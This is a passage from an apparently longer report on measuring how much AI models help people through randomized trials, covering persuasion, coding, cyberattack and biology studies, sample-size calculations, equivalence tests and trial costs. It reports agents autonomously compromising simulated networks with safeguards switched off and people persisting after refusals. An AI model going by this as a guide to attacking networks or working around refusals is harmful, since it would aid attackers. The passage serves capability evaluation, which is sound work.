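Trials are hard to run in biology partly because nobody can test the harmful task itself, and even a harmless substitute can take weeks in a laboratory. Persuasion is much easier to study because researchers can test thousands of people online, without harming anyone, and measure how much a short conversation changes their opinions of an ordinary policy.

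### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human who argued for the position, or with an AI that chatted about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Ratings can drift even without persuasion, so the researchers report each effect as a difference from the non-political chats.

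The laboratory trials randomly assigned access to a model, whereas the persuasion experiments randomly assigned participants to talk to either an AI or a human persuader. The persuasion experiments therefore compare an AI working alone with a person working alone. That comparison suits a propagandist who would hand the whole conversation to a model, and the AI's lead over an ordinary person is roughly that propagandist's uplift. The experiments do not show what a skilled persuader could do with a model's help.

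| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

A weak comparison group can easily exaggerate what AI adds, and Hackenburg and colleagues went to unusual lengths to avoid one. They chose the tournament group from 1,154 crowd workers and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, picked the policy positions and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Most later spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, but this coaching did not significantly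 improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

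The size of the lead therefore depends on the chat software. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than the debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Because the experiment measured real behavior, researchers don't have to judge whether a written answer would have worked in practice.

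Large samples make these estimates precise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over the debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points, whereas the main result of Active Site's laboratory trial was compatible with both a large benefit and a large loss.

How much harm such persuasion could do is less certain. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes debating a stranger's chatbot without pay. A trial can measure the effect of one conversation very well, but the effect on an election would depend on how many people have such conversations and how often.

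### Developers who would not work without AI

Evaluators worry that if models greatly speed up AI research, new abilities may arrive faster than developers can make them safe. The time a research task takes is easy to record, so AI research is another promising subject for trials.

In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison describes a 2025 trial by METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR could therefore compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

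The programmers took 19% longer when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a strong argument for measuring uplift instead of asking users about it, because a survey would have been wrong about even the direction of the effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the data unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

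The developers who chose not to take part were probably those who expected the most from AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68. If the developer submits only the six that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no benefit.

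Surveys and conversations with developers provide fairly good but indirect evidence that reluctance changed who took part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but METR (2026) thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It also thinks that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, and that the bias is limited because the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much this selection could matter. With assumptions that deliberately favor high speed-ups, the estimate rises from about 6% to 20%. The 20% is not meant as a best guess, but the calculation suggests that selection could hide most of a moderate effect.

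### Trials without an unaided group

One solution is to give everyone AI and the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model further. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

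This design avoids both kinds of selection, because nobody has to give up AI or choose the tasks. But like the trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, it measures only how much one model adds over another. Compared with working without AI, Fable 5 would make researchers 3.6 times as fast on this task if Opus 4.6 already makes them twice as fast, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 makes no difference.

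Researchers can also study companies as they adopt AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviewing the extra code became a bottleneck. Firms choose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial would provide. But it covers the step from coding to software output, which METR's trials of individual tasks mostly leave out, and it suggests that doubling coding speed may not double the speed of AI research.

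Evaluators can also work inside an AI company, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026, with extensive access. METR could see how AI affects real research, which a short trial cannot show. But outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tests of models on their own have problems too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

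### Reproducing papers with an agent

After finding that the best agents all scored near the maximum on CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues tested how much an agent helps people reproduce papers' results. Five of the researchers worked on 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each attempted ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without. At least one person tried each paper with the agent, and at least one tried it without.

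Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. However, the participants had helped design the study and knew when they were using the agent. The researchers also had no verified answers to check the results against, so they could not tell whether the faster work was equally accurate.

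In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, a person started the agent and it did all the work from there. The ratio of 2.11 therefore mostly compares an agent working alone with a person working alone. The researchers could have got a similar figure without asking anyone to work alongside the agent, by timing it on the 20 papers and comparing those times with the times for the unaided attempts.

### A cyberattack trial that agents overtook

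Early studies of cyberattack had weaker designs. In Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 employees spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both a search engine and the Llama 3 model. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have improved the later results. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 41 people used AI in a 24-hour hacking contest while the researchers ran AI agents on the same challenges. The participants had volunteered to use AI, so comparing them with other contestants would not be a fair test of what AI added.

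*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end. About half had access to leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

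The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started and stay motivated. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, participants with access to a model got further into the work but didn't complete more of the core tasks.

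Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. These figures are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make the AI group look slower. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

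In June 2026, a month after publishing this trial, RAND reported a very different result when AI agents attempted the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models run commands themselves, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, while participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The total cost was less than $20, and the instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person supervised but intervened only when a process stopped responding.

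Sperisen and colleagues changed both the models and the software around them, so their result does not show which mattered more. One model also saved time by using progress that another had already made on a target. They did not recruit a new group of novices, so their claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges is an inference, though a plausible one because the people running the agents had to do so little.

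### Models alone on simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can attack larger simulated networks without human help. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By May it succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

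AISI then spent five months building a much better protected network, called Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. (Help Net Security gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post gives just over five, which may refer to a single run.)

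These results do not mean that the models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### When the person hardly matters

That last omission matters less than it would have two years earlier. Let H be a person's success rate without AI, A the model's success rate alone, and T their success rate together. A trial estimates the uplift, T − H. If the model nearly always succeeds and the person only has to start it, T is close to A, so the uplift is about A − H. Evaluators can measure A without human participants and take H from an earlier control arm that attempted the same task.

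In RAND's harder challenges, H was close to zero and A later turned out to be close to one, so the uplift for someone able to run the agent would be nearly 100 percentage points. Repeating the full trial would mainly test whether novices can install the software and give it a sensible instruction, which a much smaller study could do.

A success rate per person also becomes a poor measure of danger when attackers use agents, because one person can run many copies of an agent and is less limited by their own time. At $168 a run, 100 attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost about $16,800. Two models could give users the same success rate in a trial but differ greatly in how many attacks each user could afford.

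Human trials still have uses in cybersecurity. AISI notes that a person steering the agent could improve on its results, and this may matter more on networks where defenders respond. The user's skill also matters when a model has safeguards, because some people will give up after a refusal and others will keep trying. Aguirre and colleagues want studies of people working with AI to become a standard part of cyber evaluations. The later result from Sperisen and colleagues weakens the case for repeating their trial in its original form. They argue that tests need active defenders, whom AI may also be helping, so a better trial might include them. Researchers could randomly give some teams of defenders an AI tool, have all the teams face the same attacking agent, and measure uplift as the improvement in defense.

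### Could robots do the same to biology?

Biology has not reached this point because a model cannot do the physical work by itself, but robotic laboratories could change that. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a model had designed experiments and an automated laboratory had carried them out. If such laboratories could handle every step of a dangerous project, a trial of novices' manual laboratory skills would miss most of the danger. It would be more useful to test whether the model can direct the machines and whether the laboratory's operators would notice a harmful request.

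Biology is unlikely to follow cyberattack closely, though. Anyone can install an agent on a laptop, whereas an automated laboratory is expensive, has an owner who can refuse work, and can run only the procedures it is equipped for. Someone without access to such a laboratory still has to grow the cells and assemble the DNA by hand, and measuring how much a model helps with that requires a trial with people.

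## How many participants does a trial need, and what does a null result show?

In the control arm of the 2025 laboratory trial, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Suppose researchers want to repeat the trial with a newer model and expect the same success rate in the control arm. Before recruiting anyone, they have to decide how large an effect the trial should be able to detect, and they choose a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

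Researchers also have to decide what error rates they will accept. The significance level is the chance of concluding that the model has an effect when it makes no difference. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, so a trial with 80% power misses it one time in five. With a fixed number of participants, reducing one error rate raises the other.

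### The calculation

The usual formula for the number of people in each arm, based on the normal approximation, is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The success rates without and with the model are p₁ and p₂. The significance level determines z₁, and the power determines z₂. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

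For a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, a 5% level gives z₁ = 1.645. A power of 80% gives z₂ = 0.842. The researchers therefore need:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250

Other choices give very different answers (rounded to the nearest five):

| Effect to detect | Significance level | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, 6.6% to 13.2% | 5%, one-sided | 80% | 250 |
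| Doubling | 5%, two-sided | 95% | 525 |
| Doubling | 0.5%, two-sided | 80% | 540 |
| Doubling | 0.5%, two-sided | 95% | 800 |
| Fivefold rise, 6.6% to 33% | 5%, two-sided | 95% | 55 |

The size of the effect matters far more than the other two choices. 55 people per arm are enough to detect a fivefold rise, even with strict settings.

The success rate without the model matters almost as much. With the settings in the first row, detecting a doubling takes about 70 people per arm if 18.8% succeed without the model, and about 1,800 if only 1% do. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, at a one-sided 5% level and 90% power. The formula gives 72 people per arm for that plan, close to the 75 they report. They recruited enough people for the success rates they expected, but far fewer participants succeeded.

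The formula is only approximate when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues had registered a test based on the same approximation, but there were too few successes to use it, so they switched to Fisher's exact test before they learned who was in which arm. Exact tests usually need somewhat more people, and a standard correction raises the figure of 250 to about 280.

### What the laboratory trial could have detected

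After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12% with the models) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). If the models had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably not have detected it.

With five successes in the control arm, the model arm would have needed 13 (17% of the arm, or about 2.6 times the control rate) to reach significance at the one-sided 5% level. If the model had truly doubled the success rate, its arm would have had about ten successes on average. The researchers would therefore have needed luck to detect the doubling, and a significant result would have exaggerated it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about this "winner's curse",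 which can also mislead anyone who plans the next trial around the inflated estimate.

The trial's confidence intervals are more useful than its P-value of 0.759 because they show which effects fit the data reasonably well. The P-value does not mean that there was a 76% chance that the models had no effect. If researchers calculated a 95% interval in every trial, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the interval for the risk difference runs from a drop of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. A fivefold increase lies far outside both intervals, so the trial is good evidence against a very large effect on completing all the core tasks. The trial cannot exclude a doubling, which is a rise of 6.6 points, because it lies well inside the first interval and just inside the second.

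### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "safe"

A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a dangerous one. In their review of published trials, Vaccaro and colleagues list the result for Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's planning trial as not significant, although participants with the model scored 1.7 times as high as those without it. It would be a mistake to describe that result as evidence of no uplift.

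The problem is worst in very small trials. Suppose ten people work with a model, ten work without it, and nobody succeeds without it. At least four of the ten people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the one-sided 5% level, so three successes would count as a null result. If developers could treat null results as proof of safety, they could get one most easily by recruiting very few people.

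An equivalence test removes that incentive by changing the starting assumption. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that the model has no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they choose in advance the largest effect they would consider unimportant and assume that the true effect is at least that large. They can claim that the effect is small only if the data contradict this assumption. A small trial will usually fail such a test because its confidence interval is too wide.

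The most common equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a large increase and one against a large decrease. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. A developer concerned about danger needs only the test against a large increase, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a threat.

Hong and colleagues did not set such a limit in advance. Their trial would have easily passed with a limit at a fivefold increase but failed with a limit at a doubling, since even the narrower 90% interval would extend a little above 2. The same data could therefore support a claim of safety under one limit and not under another. Statistics cannot determine the right limit, because it depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage a success would do.

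Showing that an effect is small can take more people than finding a large one. Suppose the success rate is 6.6% without the model and researchers want to rule out a rise to 13.2%, at a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. They need about 175 people per arm if the model makes no difference, but about 575 if it raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4, because the true rate is then closer to the 13.2% limit. Current models probably help at least a little with some tasks, so the second figure is more realistic for planning.

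A model can fail Amazon's rule for material uplift, which Gupta and colleagues describe, simply because the trial was too small, so failing the rule is not the same as passing an equivalence test.

### Getting more from rare successes

Researchers can learn more from the same number of participants by measuring an outcome that is more common than complete success. If 55% of people complete a step without a model, detecting a 25% relative increase, to about 69%, requires around 150 people per arm at a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. If the baseline rate is 6.6%, detecting the same relative increase requires about 3,100 people per arm.

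Active Site gives this reason for looking at separate tasks and smaller steps, where success rates were closer to 50%. But a base rate near 50% helps only in detecting relative changes. Detecting a fixed rise of 10 percentage points takes about 300 people per arm from a base of 50%, compared with about 125 from a base of 6.6%. An evaluator who cares about the number of additional successes should therefore be careful about switching to an easier task to gain precision.

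The bigger assumption is that progress on the early steps leads to more people finishing the whole task. Hong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. But in the DNA task, the model arm was ahead at every step except the last. A model may help people with the early steps, but they may then get stuck where its advice is wrong.

The statistical model that Hong and colleagues used for the steps includes a version of this assumption. It estimates one odds ratio per task for getting past any given step, so it assumes that access to the AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. In the DNA task, the observed effect changed direction at the last step. A single odds ratio averages over that change, even though the last step matters most for the danger.

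Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis of the five tasks assumes instead that the effects on different tasks are related, so it uses results from tasks where success was common to help estimate effects on tasks where it was rarer. They tested how well this approach, and one that estimated a separate effect for each task, predicted results left out of the calculation. The scores were almost the same (−309.0 and −310.8, where higher is better), so the data gave little reason to prefer sharing information between tasks. Allowing for differences in skill between participants mattered much more, since the versions without it scored below −360.

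The link between the tasks can also exaggerate the evidence. Participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding with the cells. If models helped only with the cells, more people in the model arm would get to attempt the virus task, and that arm's success rate on it could rise too. The pooled analysis could then partly count the same benefit twice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the models' effect on a single task from the effects of such prerequisites and of when each task became available.

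Active Site's public summary estimates uplift for the average novice at between 0.69 and 2.4. This matches the pooled analysis of the core tasks, which gives an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The direct comparison of the arms gives a wider interval, 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling therefore mainly raised the lower end, making it less plausible that the models greatly reduced performance. It only slightly lowered the upper end, which is the end a safety decision depends on.

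The Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, suggests changing the task instead of the analysis. Researchers would divide a procedure into independent segments and let every participant attempt each one, even after failing the previous one. More people would then reach the difficult later stages, and researchers could see where a model helps. However, multiplying the segment success rates would underestimate how many people would complete the whole procedure, because talented people tend to succeed at several segments, as they did in the laboratory trial.

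### How strict should the test be?

Vaccaro and colleagues think safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power at a 5% significance level to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

This standard can be much easier to meet than it sounds. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase, which requires only about 55 people per arm to detect from a base rate of 6.6%. With the same settings, detecting a doubling would require about 525 per arm. The laboratory trial had more than 55 people per arm and still could not rule out a doubling, so choosing a fivefold increase partly undermines their own argument about missed dangers.

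They also want lenient corrections for testing several outcomes. With 250 people per arm, a Bonferroni correction for five outcomes would cut the power to detect a doubling from 80% to about 56%. Without any correction, five independent outcomes would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time even if the model had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected P-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. That is a good rule for a report, but a developer still has to say beforehand which result will trigger action, so that it can't later choose whichever version supports the release.

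*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, because early studies set precedents in a young field and researchers have many opportunities to make choices that produce a striking finding. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

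To compare the two positions, imagine that developers test 100 models with 250 people per arm. Twenty of the models would double novices' success rate, and the other 80 make no difference. On average, the trials would have these results:

| Significance level | Dangerous models detected | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one-sided | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5%, two-sided | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

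The stricter level prevents about four false alarms but misses more than eight additional dangerous models, so it would be the better rule for these decisions only if a false alarm did more than twice as much harm as a miss. If only two of the 100 models were dangerous, the lenient level would be better only if a miss did more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss could easily be that much worse if the model helped someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. False alarms also do harm, such as when a developer withholds a useful model or refuses legitimate requests from biologists, but the developer can run another trial and correct the mistake, whereas it may discover a missed danger only after release.

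The 0.005 threshold makes more sense for scientific claims than for release decisions. Researchers who announce that AI doubles what novices can do in a laboratory should have strong evidence, because other people may cite the result for years. A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard next month can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The guidelines allow this, since they treat P-values as a continuous measure of evidence and recommend labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of pass or fail. They also advise researchers to consider equivalence tests for null or small effects, so they differ from Vaccaro and colleagues mainly on what counts as a positive finding.

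### The case for describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos reject formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. They argue that a single yes-or-no conclusion would not be meaningful because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed records of the mistakes people make and how they use the model. In their view, nobody needs one unambiguous answer, because regulators and designers do not currently use such studies for "go/no-go" decisions.

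Random assignment works even when participants vary greatly, so their first argument is not a good reason to abandon tests. The variation makes estimates less precise, which is a reason to recruit more people or to compare people of similar ability. Their position is more convincing for a trial as small as theirs. With five people in each group, a significance test could have detected only an enormous effect, but the observation that a model told people to press buttons that did not exist was useful immediately.

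Without a formal test, researchers can choose how many people to recruit using the Los Alamos rule of thumb, which is to divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group using the model should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But if each of 100 people has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds. To bring that down to 5%, researchers would need about 300 people. The rule also treats 100 beginners as a substitute for one person who makes 100 attempts, although that person might learn from each failure or keep repeating the same mistake.

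The second argument, about how people use the results, applies to a developer that wants to design a safeguard. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. To judge whether this would help, the developer needs to know where people get stuck, and a P-value would be almost no use for that. But a developer with a model ready for release does face a go/no-go decision, at least when it has promised to add safeguards or withhold the model above a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability it defined in advance. If it relies only on description, it can emphasize whichever observations favor release.

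Before the trial, a developer deciding whether to release a model could state the largest uplift it is willing to accept, then compare that limit with the trial's confidence interval. If the whole interval lies below the limit, the trial supports release without additional safeguards. If the whole interval lies above it, the developer should add safeguards or withhold the model. If the interval includes the limit, the trial is inconclusive, and the developer has to recruit more people, find other evidence or act as if the danger were real. Under this rule, a developer willing to accept anything short of a threefold increase could have taken some reassurance from the 2025 laboratory result, but a developer unwilling to accept a doubling could not.

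## What does a trial cost compared with a benchmark?

Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's February 2026 post for METR. He estimates that one biology benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), cost $0.4 million and that the broader LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. He concludes that cost is less of a barrier to trials than people might assume. But a developer can run an existing benchmark on its next model for very little money, whereas repeating a trial requires new participants.

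With 153 participants, each scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions, the trial cost about $12,400 per participant ($1.9 million / 153) and about $80 per scheduled hour of participation ($1.9 million / 23,868 hours). These averages include the control arm, so the cost per person who had access to a model was nearly $25,000. They also spread the cost of one-off work, such as designing and piloting the tasks, across all participants. One more participant would have cost much less than $12,400 if the laboratory had a free place, and possibly much more if it was full. Space was limited, so Active Site ran separate morning and afternoon sessions.

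The $1.9 million may also leave out some of the trial's costs. Hong and colleagues thank several companies for help with recruitment, space and equipment, and staff at six AI developers for help with design and operations. If some of this help was free or discounted, a group without the same contacts would have to pay more.

### Another participant, another model

Job adverts give a rough idea of what each extra participant costs. Active Site's advert for a *Research Protocol Technician* offered $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400 for eight weeks of part-time work from September to November 2026. The job closely resembles taking part in the 2025 trial, because in both, people with little biology experience teach themselves laboratory techniques. For 156 hours, the pay would be between $4,300 and $6,500. At that rate, paying all 153 participants in 2025 would have taken between a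 third and a half of the budget.

Righetti says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true when existing participants get one more model to choose from, as they did when GPT-5 came out. But such a trial measures the combined effect of all the models and can't show how much the new one added. To measure one model separately, researchers need another arm. Pay alone for another 77 people would cost between $330,000 and $500,000, about as much as creating the entire VCT.

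Participants with more training cost more. A 2026 advert for a similar project, *Synthetic Biology Associate*, offered students and recent graduates with laboratory experience $30 an hour, only 14% more than Active Site paid its novices. The extra cost would come mainly from the hours, since each person would work 25 hours a week for 16 weeks and earn $12,000 before any bonus. Hourly rates matter more for established professionals. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had used law students because practicing lawyers' time was too expensive.

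### The cost of testing ten models

Suppose that half of the $1.9 million went on things that Active Site can use again, such as the tasks, equipment and procedures, and the other half on things that each new trial needs, at about $6,200 per participant. (The real split is not public, but the adverts suggest that this is a reasonable guess.) Suppose also that running a benchmark on a new model costs $10,000 in staff time and computing. The totals would be:

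| Approach | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that costs as much as the VCT | $0.41 million | $0.5 million |
| Benchmark that costs as much as LAB-Bench | $2.91 million | $3 million |
| Separate trials, each set up from nothing | $1.9 million | $19 million |
| Separate trials that reuse the laboratory and tasks | $1.9 million | $10.5 million |

Even if Active Site reused everything it could, its trials would cost more than a benchmark priced like LAB-Bench by the third model tested. By the tenth, they would cost 3.5 times as much as that benchmark and about 20 times as much as one priced like the VCT. Active Site does seem to be reusing its setup, since it advertised the same job on the same terms in the same neighborhood for the summer of 2026.

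Testing several models in one trial saves money because they can share a control arm. With 77 people per arm, a trial of three models would need 308 people and cost about $2.9 million, compared with $3.8 million for three separate trials in the same laboratory. However, the developers would all need to have their models ready at the same time.

The benchmark figures assume that one set of questions remains useful for all ten models. A benchmark meant to rule out danger may stop being useful much sooner. If models outscored the experts on each benchmark after only two models had been tested, ten models would require five benchmarks. Those would cost $2.1 million at the VCT's price and $14.6 million at LAB-Bench's, and the LAB-Bench total is more than the cost of ten trials in a reused laboratory. Righetti similarly argues in a footnote that the annual costs of trials and benchmarks become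 more comparable because models beat most benchmarks within months.

His argument works for expensive benchmarks, but a cheap one could be replaced every few months and still cost far less than a trial. The harder problem is writing the replacement, which may not be possible. The VCT could not rule out danger in the leading models even when it was new, so five benchmarks at $0.4 million each would not necessarily have included one that could rule it out.

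A fair comparison also has to consider how small an effect a trial can detect. Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. Under the same cost assumptions, a trial with a reasonable chance of detecting a doubling would need about 500 people and cost $4.1 million, and ten such trials would cost $32 million. A trial designed to detect only a fivefold increase would need about 110 people and cost $1.6 million. Evaluators who are worried about small effects have to pay far more than $1.9 million.

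Benchmarks are also cheaper because most users do not pay to create them. Reflection, for example, tested 13 models on questions that SecureBio had already written. Trials could share some costs in the same way. Experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected "huge economies of scale" from shared libraries of tasks, to which a group of organizations could contribute. These would make trials cheaper to design, but researchers would still have to pay the participants in each new trial.

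### What money does not readily buy

Righetti reports that Active Site's trial needed the full attention of four people for over a year. They had to design and test the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work could start. An outside ethics board reviewed the plan and every later change. During the trial, someone had to keep the two arms apart, collect samples without revealing which arm they came from, and keep 153 beginners safe in a working laboratory.

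Running a trial requires an unusual mix of skills. A research associate job advertised at Active Site involves running pilot experiments, preparing biological materials, assessing participants' samples, supervising sessions and repairing equipment, and pays $65,000 to $80,000 a year. Righetti thinks people who are excellent at operations are especially hard to find.

Suitable participants can be scarce too. Gupta and colleagues report that recruiters for Amazon's trial of attack plans invited over 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and staff checked each one by hand. Only 527 ended up in the study, partly because of the trial's narrow limits on scientific training.

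Grading also took a lot of work. The participants produced about 700 plans, counting first and revised versions separately, and four to six experts evaluated each one. That is 2,800 to 4,200 evaluations, or roughly 40 to 60 for each of the 67 experts. If an evaluation took an hour, grading would have taken about one and a half to two years of full-time work. The graders also had to be specialists, such as people with doctorates in the relevant science or a decade of counterterrorism work.

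Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this grading is expensive and hard to scale. They suggest that an AI system could give the first scores and experts could check them. This might save a lot of time, but the AI grader could make the same mistakes as the model that helped write the plan. Researchers would first have to compare its scores with those of human experts, so they would still need to hire some experts. Grading is less of a problem in laboratory trials. Active Site could use machines to count cells and check DNA sequences, and none of its main results depended on an expert's guess about whether a plan would work.

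### Is staff a bigger barrier than money?

Righetti argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talent, not cost. He helped run the trial, so he is well placed to know, but his post also encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, which gives him a reason to emphasize the shortage.

A broader survey gives a different picture. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics how much various barriers had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly):

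| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
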